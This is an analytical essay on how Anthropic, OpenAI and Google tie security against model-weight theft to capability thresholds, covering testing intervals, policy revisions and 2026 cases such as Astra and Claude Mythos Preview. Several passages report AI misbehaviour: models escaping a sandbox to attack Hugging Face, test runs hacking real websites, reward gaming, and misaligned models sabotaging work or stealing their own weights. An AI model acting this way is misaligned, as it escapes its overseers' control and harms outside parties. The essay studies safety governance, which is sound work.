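A requirement to have security in place before training is hard to apply, because nobody knows exactly when a model will become dangerous. Anthropic therefore planned to evaluate its models at intervals during training, using tests meant to give early warning.

The policy set the testing intervals in effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computing. If a company uses twice as many chip-hours and new methods make each hour three times as productive, its effective compute rises sixfold. Anthropic would test after every fourfold rise, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and in the tools a model can use.

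The tests were supposed to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose that point is 600 units, so the tests trigger at 100. In the worst case, staff test the model at 99 units, find nothing, and test it next at four times that, or 396 units. That test triggers with 204 units left. If training took 30 days to get from 99 to 396 units and continues at the same steady pace, staff have about 20 days to finish the tests before the model reaches 600.

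More generally, if tests come after every k-fold rise and trigger b times below the danger point, the furthest a run can get before a test triggers is

k/b of the danger point

With k = 4 and b = 6, that is two thirds. The scheme fails if the buffer is smaller than the interval. If the danger point is 600 units and the tests actually trigger at 200, staff could test at 199, find nothing, and not test again until 796, well after the model became dangerous.

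Anthropic made the tests easy to pass so that they would trigger early. To test whether a model could survive on its own in the real world, Anthropic listed five sample tasks that would each take an expert 2 to 8 hours, such as setting up a fake copy of Anthropic's service to collect customers' access keys. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten attempts, and passing half the tasks counted as a warning. Anthropic also promised to fine-tune checkpoints before testing them during training, because an unfinished model can seem weaker than it would be after fine-tuning.

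If a test triggered and ASL-3 security was ready, Anthropic would activate the security and continue training. If the security wasn't ready, Anthropic would pause the run and check whether the test had been too cautious. If the model really was close to the danger point, the pause would last until the security was in place. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a long pause.

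If the developer pauses training, a thief can still continue training a stolen checkpoint. In the example, the paused checkpoint would stay at 396 units under ASL-2 security. A rival that stole it could reach 600 with another 204 units, about a third of what it would need from scratch. Few criminal groups could do this, but a state might. The scheme was therefore much safer if the company had finished strengthening its security before the warning came.

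### Locking down and deleting the weights

The policy also covered the possibility that tests would come too late and find that a model had already passed the next threshold during training. Anthropic would then immediately lock down access to the weights, and its chief executive, head of security and others would decide whether the danger justified deleting them.

Of these steps, only deletion can end containment risk, but the policy's first version required only a meeting about it. The second version was stricter on paper, saying that Anthropic would delete the weights if it could neither provide the required security nor find adequate temporary protection.

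Version 3.4 has no deletion provision, and deleting a dangerous model could now break Anthropic's separate promise to preserve its models.

### Why refusals didn't count

Under the first version of the policy, a model needed ASL-3 measures if it was already dangerous, or if someone could make it dangerous for less than 1 percent of its total training cost. Methods could include fine-tuning the model, writing better prompts and connecting it to other tools. Anthropic thought a thief could almost certainly remove trained refusals within that budget, so it judged a model by its underlying knowledge and abilities and addressed refusals in the deployment rules.

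The standard also applied if the model was dangerous at any stage of training, such as after pre-training but before it was trained to refuse requests. Without this rule, a company could have lowered its security requirements by training the finished model to refuse, while still storing a checkpoint that was more likely to comply.

The 1 percent limit is out of date. Ordinary post-training can still fit within it, but the reasoning training for DeepSeek-R1 and Olmo 3 Think took several times as much. Testers who stopped at 1 percent could have missed abilities that a well-equipped thief would add. Anthropic dropped the figure in 2024 and promised instead to match the effort it expected from potential adversaries. This standard is better for assessing the risk of theft, because a state can spend far more on a stolen model than a criminal can, but outsiders will find it harder to check.

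### Looser tests in version 2

Anthropic issued version 2.0 in October 2024, after a year of trying to follow the first version. On its page of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) lists where it fell short. It finished one set of tests three days late. It ran some tests without basic ways of getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step. In one domain, it didn't specifically design the tests to give the sixfold buffer.

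Anthropic judged that all of this had posed minimal risk. The missing buffer still matters most, because the fourfold interval guarantees nothing without it. The company explained that it had relied on observation and rough estimates because it couldn't confidently predict the size of a buffer with its methods.

Version 2.0 therefore dropped the fixed buffer. It required Anthropic to make a case that each model was far enough from the dangerous thresholds, and it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six so that staff could test more thoroughly. It retained the promise not to train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. Anthropic withdrew an earlier promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation because it judged that those models weren't yet dangerous enough to need it.

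At the same time, Anthropic described the security it was planning for ASL-3. Researchers would get tools that worked without direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to give a reason, get a colleague's approval and use a hardware key, and the access would be temporary. The company would also plant decoys, including fake weight files, to detect intruders. It said many of these measures were already in place.

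Version 2.1, in March 2025, added a threshold for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also removed the promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below.

### ASL-3 security for Claude Opus 4

On May 22, 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and activated ASL-3 protections for the first time. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, though it hadn't established this. The protections included filters against dangerous requests and more than 100 security controls, such as two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on outgoing data.

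ASL-3 security had to protect against criminals, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees, and state hackers using broad, untargeted methods. It did not have to stop a state that specifically targeted Anthropic or about ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

Anthropic had narrowed the standard further on May 14, eight days before the release. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Version 2.2 excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider a state had compromised. The introduction to that version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

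Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reprints the changelog in which the company gave its reasons. For chemical and biological weapons, the company was most worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. A universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably gets past a model's safeguards, seemed more likely to cause this than theft. Only a few employees might be able to steal the model, so excluding them would make little difference. For automated AI research, the company was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

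The argument about numbers is partly right. If 20 employees can copy the weights and each has an independent 0.1 percent chance of leaking them, the chance of a leak is only about 2 percent. But one leak, like that of Miqu, can give any number of people a model without safeguards, and a developer can fix a jailbreak more easily than it can undo a leak.

The exclusion also means that Anthropic's ASL-3 isn't equivalent to RAND's SL3, which includes defences against an employee with sensitive access. The timing looks bad too, since Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it first had to meet it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company had reassessed the threats or was matching the rule to the security it had managed to build.

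They also can't tell how long the full set of controls had protected Claude Opus 4 before its release on May 22. By then, the weights had already been through training and testing. The original policy required ASL-3 security before training, but Anthropic announced the activation of ASL-3 and the model's release together.

### Promises and recommendations in version 3

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Version 3 separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table summarises both for the four thresholds in version 3.4, with an emphasis on theft.

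| What the AI can do | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the rare experts needed to develop new types | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses | Security roughly at RAND SL4 |
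| Sabotage an organisation that relies on it heavily | Publish its abilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | Restrict and monitor AI systems inside companies |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work and publish risk reports | Security roughly at RAND SL4, plus controls on insiders, including the chief executive |

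Williams and Freund note that Anthropic kept its existing protections but weakened its promises about future ones. Version 2 of the policy presented protection against theft by states as something Anthropic would provide once its models were capable enough. The company now recommends this protection to everyone without committing to provide it alone. It has also dropped the implied promise to pause if it can't keep risks acceptable, although it says it may still choose to.

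Anthropic recommends that developers protect their model weights against the strongest plausible thieves who are outside a credible system of rules for the whole industry. Companies and states inside such a system wouldn't have to treat one another as threats.

The threshold for automated research is high. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI probably helped to double the overall rate of progress. In the company's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each normally triple in a year, a ninefold gain in total. Doubling the rate would fit two years' progress into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). A model could be very valuable to a foreign AI programme long before it reached this threshold.

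For the years before then, Anthropic relies on a *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, a public list of goals it calls ambitious but not binding. One goal was to start unconventional research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that it had launched them, and it replaced the goal with more detailed ones. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has met or changed, so readers can compare the old goals with the new ones. Starting a research project is a much smaller step than using its results to protect a model.

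### One company among several

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can get the result everyone wants. The danger to the public depends on what all the leading developers do. If a careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company loses its influence and its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said in the policy that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

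One company can remove only part of the overall risk of theft. Suppose three developers have equally dangerous models, and each has a 2 percent chance of losing the weights in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 percent. If one company cuts its own risk to 0.5 percent, that chance falls to 4.4 percent. Even if that company had perfect security, the chance would still be about 4 percent.

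So Anthropic is right that it can't make the world safe from model theft on its own, but the calculation assumes that all the models are equally dangerous. If one company is well ahead, its weights are the ones most worth stealing, and its rivals' poor security exposes only weaker models. Version 3.4 partly allows for this. Anthropic promises to delay development if it judges the evidence clear that only it has, or will soon have, a model above the automated research threshold. The delay would last until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained.

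The argument also applies better to pauses than to security. A company that pauses falls behind, while one that protects its weights well may spend more and work more slowly but also keeps rivals from catching up by theft. A developer that fears losing its lead therefore has a selfish reason to invest in security even if nobody else does. However, the strongest protection takes years to build, so a company that hasn't prepared may be able to meet a strict standard only by pausing.

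Anthropic took a different view of its rivals in 2023. The first version of the policy allowed it to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state rushing towards disaster, but Anthropic warned in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models wouldn't make its own acceptable. Version 2 extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The promise to pause was therefore always conditional, but Williams and Freund point out that many people thought it was unconditional and Anthropic didn't correct them.

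Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real but criticise Anthropic's response to it. If only strong regulation can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. They say the company could also have made promises that are easy to keep, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys very capable models. They worry that other companies will copy Anthropic's weaker promises without copying its new reports.

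On balance, they still prefer an honest policy to promises the company wouldn't keep. They also say the old rules gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force the company to take very expensive measures or to stop.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that fixed thresholds now bind the company. He expects Anthropic to change a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously if a model seems dangerous without crossing one. Anthropic revised the threshold for automated research in April 2026 and again in July. It called the first revision a clarification and said, when making the second, that the threshold had proved difficult to define in practice. A rival or regulator can't rely on a limit that the company can redefine as its models approach it.

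### What the risk reports add

The other main addition in version 3 is a risk report every three to six months. The reports assess the company's models and safeguards together and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify the risks. They must also describe the security of each model they cover.

The first, Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), rated the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as very low but not negligible, and listed controls against weight theft among the reasons. It also confirmed that the company deployed Claude Opus 4.6 internally before releasing it, as it had with its other leading models.

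In the August report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned AI from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed a system called Model 2, which its staff used heavily for coding and other work but which it had no plans to release. According to thezvi, Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, one of the company's strongest models. If the policy had applied only to released models, Anthropic might never have mentioned it.

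The reports have also exposed mistakes. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic left its bioweapon filters off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. This was a failure of deployment safeguards, and exploiting it would not have required stealing the model.

But a company can report only the problems it notices. As thezvi points out, Anthropic overlooked 141,006 test runs in which a model had unintended access to the internet, including three in which it hacked real websites. The company found them only when incidents at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. Secret copying of a weight file could be at least as easy to miss.

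Two outside reviews provide some check, though neither audited how well Anthropic protects its weights. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on the company's internal version of the August report, and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed it but made no redactions. METR, which received extensive private data from Anthropic, agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

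### A model that is dangerous mainly if stolen

Risk reports must cover every publicly deployed model. Under version 3.4, they must also cover a model Anthropic uses internally if the company has determined that it could pose risks of high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and if those risks significantly exceed those of models in earlier reports. Any model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research for the company is included automatically.

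Suppose Anthropic trains a specialised biology model to help its staff develop tests. The model is poor at programming, has no access to sensitive systems and works only under supervision, so it is unlikely to sabotage the company or speed up AI research. But a terrorist group that obtained the model could use it to help create a dangerous virus.

The policy wouldn't require Anthropic to include this model in a risk report before release. If the company released it, the model would have to be in the next report. If it was also significantly more capable than the models already assessed, its release would require a separate analysis straight away, because chemical and biological weapons are on the list of risks for public models but not for internal ones. The duty to report such a model therefore begins with release, which is the assumption that the idea of containment risk was meant to correct.

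The same goes for a model that would mainly help a thief break into computers. Hacking isn't one of the four thresholds for any model, which thezvi calls odd. The rule doesn't cover a finished model that nobody is using or the checkpoints of a run still in progress, because the company hasn't deployed them.

The earlier wording may have been broader. Williams and Freund quote version 3.0 as covering internal models that could pose "significant risks above and beyond" those of public models, with no restriction to misalignment or automated research. A biology model that would be dangerous if stolen could have met that description. Anthropic's changelog lists new rules for updates between reports and for the dates they cover, but not a narrower scope.

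In practice, the gap may be small. Leading models are general, so one that is unusually good at biology is probably also good at AI research and would qualify for that reason. A stolen model that could automate research for a rival might also count as an automated research risk. Once a model qualifies, its report must also cover weapons risks and security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists weight security among the measures for blocking a misaligned model, and many of the same controls would hinder a human thief.

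Anthropic has also gone further than its rules require. It said that the February report considered all its models, including those it ran only internally, and it assessed a version of Claude Opus 4.6 with reduced refusals. The August report mentions an internal model broadly similar to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had already assessed separately. Because these steps were voluntary, Anthropic could choose not to take them for a model it would rather not discuss.

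Even a model that falls under the rule may not appear in a report until almost seven months after staff start using it, because each report may leave out the 30 days before its publication and the next may follow six months later. If Anthropic determines that the model poses markedly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has to publish an analysis within 30 days, but it has no deadline for making that determination. The 2023 policy would have required the security to be in place before training.

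Anthropic could close most of the gap with two changes to the policy's wording. It could add chemical and biological weapons to the risks that require a report to include an internal model, as it already does for updates on public models. It could also have the reports cover stored models, whether or not anyone is using them.

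## OpenAI's Astra: safeguards required while a model is still in development

OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of its most dangerous models, even those it never releases. Anthropic has dropped a similar promise to have its security ready before it trains a dangerous model. OpenAI first had to apply its rule in August 2026, to a model called Astra that was unusually good at breaking into computers.

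### When each threshold requires security

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger.

In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it can automate entire attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It is rated Critical if it can find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

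OpenAI's framework requires filters and other protections against misuse before a High model is deployed, and during development too if the model is Critical. Security against theft starts during development even for High models, which OpenAI promises "appropriate security controls as they are developed". For a model that is High only because it speeds up AI research, security is the only safeguard the framework requires.

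It is less clear when in development those controls must be ready. OpenAI formally decides whether a model is High by reviewing test results that its staff compile before deployment. A model could have High capability for weeks before anyone makes that decision. OpenAI also promises to start working on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, but that doesn't ensure they will be in place when the model crosses it.

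The rules for the Critical threshold are stricter. OpenAI must have safety and security controls during development for any model that has reached the threshold or that it forecasts will reach it, whether or not it plans to release the model. It must also halt further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would meet a Critical standard. As of April 2025 it had not specified them, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached the threshold.

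The framework's security list therefore applies to High models. It includes encryption, strict limits on access, multi-person approval for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. Unlike RAND's levels, the list doesn't specify which attackers it should stop. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version better than its predecessor but not much of a commitment, because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

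### Differences from the 2023 version

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) linked security more closely to forecasts and to tests during training.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Security at the lower threshold | Ready by the time a model reaches "high", with a forecast enough to trigger the work | "As they are developed", for High models |
| Limit on development | No further development if the risk is still "critical" after safeguards | Halt at Critical until OpenAI has specified the standards |
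| Tests during training | Whenever effective compute more than doubles, or after a major advance in methods | On a selected checkpoint, if forecasts suggest a severe risk before release |
| Critical ability to find and exploit zero-days | Across all software projects | In many well-defended critical systems |

The 2023 version rated each model's risk before and after safeguards. It based the model's security requirements on the pre-safeguard rating, so training a model to refuse harmful requests couldn't justify weaker protection against theft. OpenAI also distinguished measures against the risks of possessing a model from measures against the risks of using it, as Anthropic had done three months earlier.

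One of the examples in the 2023 version resembles what later happened with Astra. In it, staff find a better way to prompt a model and now expect the next model to reach "critical" in cybersecurity within six months, when its training ends. The dangerous weights don't exist yet, but OpenAI stops training the next model until it has adequate safeguards, and adds security against every kind of thief who would newly want the weights.

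The testing schedule alone wouldn't have guaranteed such a warning. OpenAI had no fixed buffer like Anthropic's, so a model could pass the danger point by a factor of almost two between tests. But the 2023 rule required tests during training, whereas under the 2025 framework they depend on OpenAI's forecasts.

The 2025 version is more cautious in one respect, because a model no longer has to defeat all software to count as Critical. A model that could break into many well-defended systems, but not all, might have counted only as High under the old wording.

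### From the July intrusion to the September release

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, and compromised parts of the AI company Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the models planned and carried out the attack autonomously. OpenAI says Astra, which was still in development, was not involved.

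OpenAI immediately stopped running its leading models in research clusters for any work that let them execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to execute code, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks, which halted some of Astra's training, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and a later update.

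On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, based on expert assessments and evaluations from the previous few days. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model at the time, only as High. It then introduced stricter security for Astra and paused any internal work with the model that didn't yet meet the new requirements.

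The halt was partial. By August 18, some of Astra's training and evaluation met the new standard and could proceed, but OpenAI still had to move many workloads into stricter environments. It moved safety and alignment work first. The 2023 framework said that a limit on development shouldn't prevent work that makes a model safer, but in 2026 even this work apparently had to meet the new requirements.

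| Work | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Research runs in which leading models could execute code or use the internet | Stopped them after the July intrusion, then restored them case by case |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Paused it for two weeks after the intrusion |
| Astra work that met the new security requirements | Let it continue |
| Astra work that didn't meet them | Paused it until staff could move or improve it, starting with safety and alignment |
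| The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Held it back while smaller runs tested the safeguards |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Was still holding them back on September 1 |

The first pause didn't cover runs in which the models couldn't execute code or reach the internet, and the two-week pause covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI didn't mention stopping pre-training in either announcement, but it also didn't announce an exemption for any kind of Astra work.

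On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical, the first model to receive that rating. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra found and used two zero-days during this test. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

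OpenAI had already restarted the large reinforcement learning run on August 28. On September 3, it released the model as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after saying it couldn't rule out Critical ability. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

It is unclear whether OpenAI followed its own framework. Read strictly, the framework required OpenAI to halt all of Astra's development until it had specified a Critical standard. OpenAI could argue that the requirements it set in August were that standard, or that on August 7 it hadn't yet established that Astra was Critical. But it hasn't published a Critical security list as detailed as the one for High. OpenAI had expected to finish an update to the framework before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework on August 18, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules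 post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### Protecting Astra's weights and checkpoints

OpenAI's August 7 list included enhanced protection and encryption for model weights. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document published with the model, adds that the company used encryption and tighter access controls to protect Astra's checkpoints. A thief could run a stolen checkpoint or finish training it.

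Astra's weights had some protection before August. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May, lists encryption for unreleased weights in storage and in transit. It also lists approval by several people, detailed logs of who accesses the weights, and limits on how quickly anyone can obtain model parameters through an interface. By default, programs running a model have restricted access to outside networks.

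OpenAI has not explained what the August encryption added. The company may have given each checkpoint its own key, reduced the number of people and programs that could decrypt the files, or encrypted checkpoints that the earlier system had missed. Some of these changes would protect the model much more than others. Separate keys, for example, would add little protection if many training programs could still obtain them.

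Other changes made the research environment itself harder to break into:

- OpenAI strengthened the sandboxes for code written by its models and for software that their outputs could compromise.
- It isolated risky workloads so that an intruder who took over one of them couldn't reach the internet or other internal networks from there.
- It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, reduced permanent access rights and improved its security logs.

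OpenAI made these changes mainly to contain its own models, but most would also hinder a human thief. Network isolation makes it harder to send a checkpoint out, and reducing permanent access rights leaves fewer accounts worth stealing.

The new monitoring offers less protection against theft by people. Automated detectors inspect a model's internal activity, reasoning and tool use, and alert staff if the model seems to be stealing data or attacking a system. They wouldn't detect an administrator copying an encrypted file or an intruder using a stolen password, because the model isn't involved. Staff have to rely on ordinary security logs to detect those thefts.

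A model with strong hacking abilities can make the theft of its own weights more likely. The 2025 framework lists OpenAI's own infrastructure among the systems a Critical model might attack. If the model were misaligned, it could use those abilities to look for a way to reach the checkpoints, and a dishonest employee with access to the model could do the same, so protecting the weights includes containing the model.

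OpenAI divided the dangers of such a model into misuse by malicious people and unauthorised actions by the model itself, and said the second applies during internal development as well as public use. But misuse can also happen during development if someone steals the weights, and OpenAI's protections against malicious users would then do little to prevent it. Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests in tests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but a thief could undo the training behind those refusals. The thief would then have a model that OpenAI says can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access.

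### The gap before the finding

OpenAI could evaluate Astra only after it had weights to test. If the version tested in early August had Critical ability, those weights existed before the tests showed it and before the strictest controls applied, because OpenAI introduced those controls in response to the results. The two-week pause after the July intrusion had included some of Astra's training, but no public information shows whether checkpoints from that period were already Critical.

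The gap lasted at least the few days that the evaluation took. It may have been much longer, since OpenAI hasn't said when it saved the tested version or when the ability emerged. It's also unclear when the gap ended. On August 18, many workloads that OpenAI had paused were still waiting to move to the new environments. Pausing them didn't remove their checkpoints from storage, but OpenAI may have strengthened the protection of those files before the move.

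There is no public evidence that anyone stole Astra's weights during this period. The weights had OpenAI's ordinary protection, and the company had begun to strengthen its research clusters before it had the results for Astra. It began that work after the July intrusion, which didn't involve Astra, and the early start probably shortened the gap.

The length of such a gap has three parts. Suppose a model gains a dangerous ability, and the next test starts w days later. The evaluation takes e days, and the company then needs s days to apply stronger security. The weights spend

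w + e + s days

under the old protection. If the company instead starts preparing f days before the ability appears, the gap shrinks to s − f days, or to zero if f is at least as large as s. The figures below are invented, and the waiting time is the average for tests at regular intervals.

| Approach | Wait for test | Evaluation | Applying security | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test every four weeks | 14 days | 5 days | 21 days | 40 days |
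| Test every week | 3.5 days | 5 days | 21 days | 29.5 days |
| Test every four weeks, with the secure environment already built | 14 days | 5 days | 1 day | 20 days |
| Start preparing 10 days before the ability appears | none | none | 11 days remaining | 11 days |
| Start preparing 30 days before the ability appears | none | none | none | none |

Here, building the secure environment in advance helps more than testing four times as often. Even continuous testing would leave a 26-day gap if the company had to build that environment after getting the result.

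A gap of a few weeks can matter if a capable state is trying to steal the model. At a theft rate of 5 percent a month, the chance of losing the weights within 40 days is about 6.4 percent. If the strongest controls cut the rate to 0.5 percent a month, that chance falls to about 0.7 percent.

A rule that waits for a test to show that a model has crossed a threshold can't avoid the gap, because the model must cross the threshold first. A company can avoid the gap only by acting at a lower level of ability, acting on a forecast, or protecting every model strongly enough from the start. OpenAI tightened security when it couldn't rule out that Astra had Critical ability, 25 days before it confirmed the rating. If it had waited for confirmation, the stricter controls would have come only two days before the release.

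Deciding when a model becomes dangerous is also partly a matter of judgment. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes tests in which models tried to find and exploit zero-days in real systems. Astra succeeded on 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the most difficult category. OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" well-defended systems, and no score on such a test marks the change from High to Critical. Weights just below the threshold can be nearly as useful to a thief as those just above it.

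Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also makes security a condition of both further development and release once a model reaches certain dangerous abilities. Google recommends protection slightly above RAND's SL2 for models that could greatly help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI progress, and SL4 for those that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. But Google may judge lower security adequate, for example because it matches that of similar models elsewhere, and may publish the weights if it thinks the benefits outweigh the risks. The framework requires a full assessment of a new model only before its first external deployment, so the model could cross a threshold in training before Google formally determines that it has. Google may test checkpoints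 earlier, and Google DeepMind (2025) said that it also applies security measures before models reach the thresholds. Google accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that could greatly help with cyberattacks, but thinks stronger security for such models would probably hold back innovation too much.

### Forecasts and default protection

The 2025 framework already allows OpenAI to act on a forecast that a model will become Critical. It isn't known whether the company made such a forecast for Astra. In June 2025, OpenAI announced its preparations while its models were still approaching the High threshold for biology. For Astra, its first announcement came the day after it concluded it couldn't rule out Critical ability. It may have prepared privately, but many of Astra's workloads still had to move or change afterwards.

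Forecasts work best for abilities that improve steadily from one model to the next. GPT-5.6 Sol's results on hacking tests could have helped OpenAI estimate what a stronger successor would do. A forecast can still fail if a new training method produces a sudden jump in ability. It is also useful only if it comes early enough for the company to build the necessary protection, which may take weeks for a sandbox and years for a specially designed data centre.

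Some dangers also emerge long after training ends. In OpenAI's 2023 example, a better way of prompting makes existing models more capable, and connecting a model to new tools can do the same. A thief could then do more with the same stored weights. OpenAI therefore treats any one test result as a minimum estimate of a model's abilities. A company that reserves its best security for models that have failed a test may leave others less protected because it hasn't yet discovered their dangers.

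A developer could deal with this problem more directly by assuming that any training run likely to beat its best model will produce dangerous weights, and by storing those weights under its strongest security from the first checkpoint. It could relax the controls later if tests showed that the model was less capable than expected. Testing too late would then keep unnecessary security in place for a while, instead of leaving dangerous weights poorly protected.

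Encrypting checkpoints and limiting who can decrypt them needn't interrupt training much, but isolating every experiment is far more disruptive. OpenAI reported that the August changes were very costly and delayed its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If it had required all these protections for every small experiment, researchers would probably have had good reason to look for ways around the rules.

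A developer could therefore apply strict storage security to all its leading models by default and use forecasts to decide when to build the more expensive environments. OpenAI already does some of this by encrypting unreleased weights regardless of the model's abilities. Outsiders can't tell how strict its default security is, because the company doesn't say which attackers that security is meant to stop or how much stronger Astra's is.

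Since the release, OpenAI has proposed checks at an earlier stage. On September 28, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment, beginning with sandboxes during research. Documentation before reinforcement learning would come well before a release decision, but pre-training has usually finished by the time reinforcement learning starts, so the developer already has a base model worth stealing.

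## Claude Mythos Preview and models kept from release

OpenAI released Astra less than a month after saying that it couldn't rule out Critical ability. In April 2026, Anthropic had instead given Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and exploit them without human help. Few other cases show how much theft risk remains when a company keeps a finished model from the public.

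Anthropic withheld the model voluntarily. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's scaling policy did not require the decision.

### Six weeks before the announcement

In February, Mythos Preview was still in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the model began to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. Any abandoned checkpoints it kept were probably almost as capable as their replacements and just as easy for a thief to run.

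Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic added a step before wide internal use. Staff could previously use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. This time, Anthropic kept the first usable version away from its coding agents for 24 hours while a small group ran about a dozen sets of tests. The testers replayed a week of real staff requests to see how the model would respond. They also tried to get it to steal its own weights or the company's most important encryption keys, and it refused even under pressure.

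The review was meant to find out whether the model would damage Anthropic's systems. None of the tests Anthropic lists examined how well the company protected the weights from human thieves.

Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on February 24, the same day version 3 of the company's scaling policy took effect. The most capable model discussed in Anthropic's February risk report was Claude Opus 4.6, so the public had no analysis of Mythos Preview until April 7, when Anthropic announced the model and its partner programme, Project Glasswing. A few outside pilot users had tried earlier versions.

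Partners could use the model through Anthropic's API or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. That doesn't establish where the weights were, because a cloud company can sell access to a model that runs on someone else's machines. But restricting a model to a few customers doesn't necessarily limit how many companies host its weights.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Effect on theft risk |
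|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic resumes training from a saved checkpoint | Several valuable copies probably exist already |
| February 24 | Staff start using an early version | More people and AI agents work with the model |
| Early April | Anthropic starts a company-wide security effort | Protection begins to improve |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces the model and its partner programme | Potential thieves learn what the model can do |
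| May 28 | Anthropic says it will soon offer similar models to all customers | Comparable weights will soon be on more servers |
| Early summer | Most teams complete their security goals | Stronger protection is largely in place |

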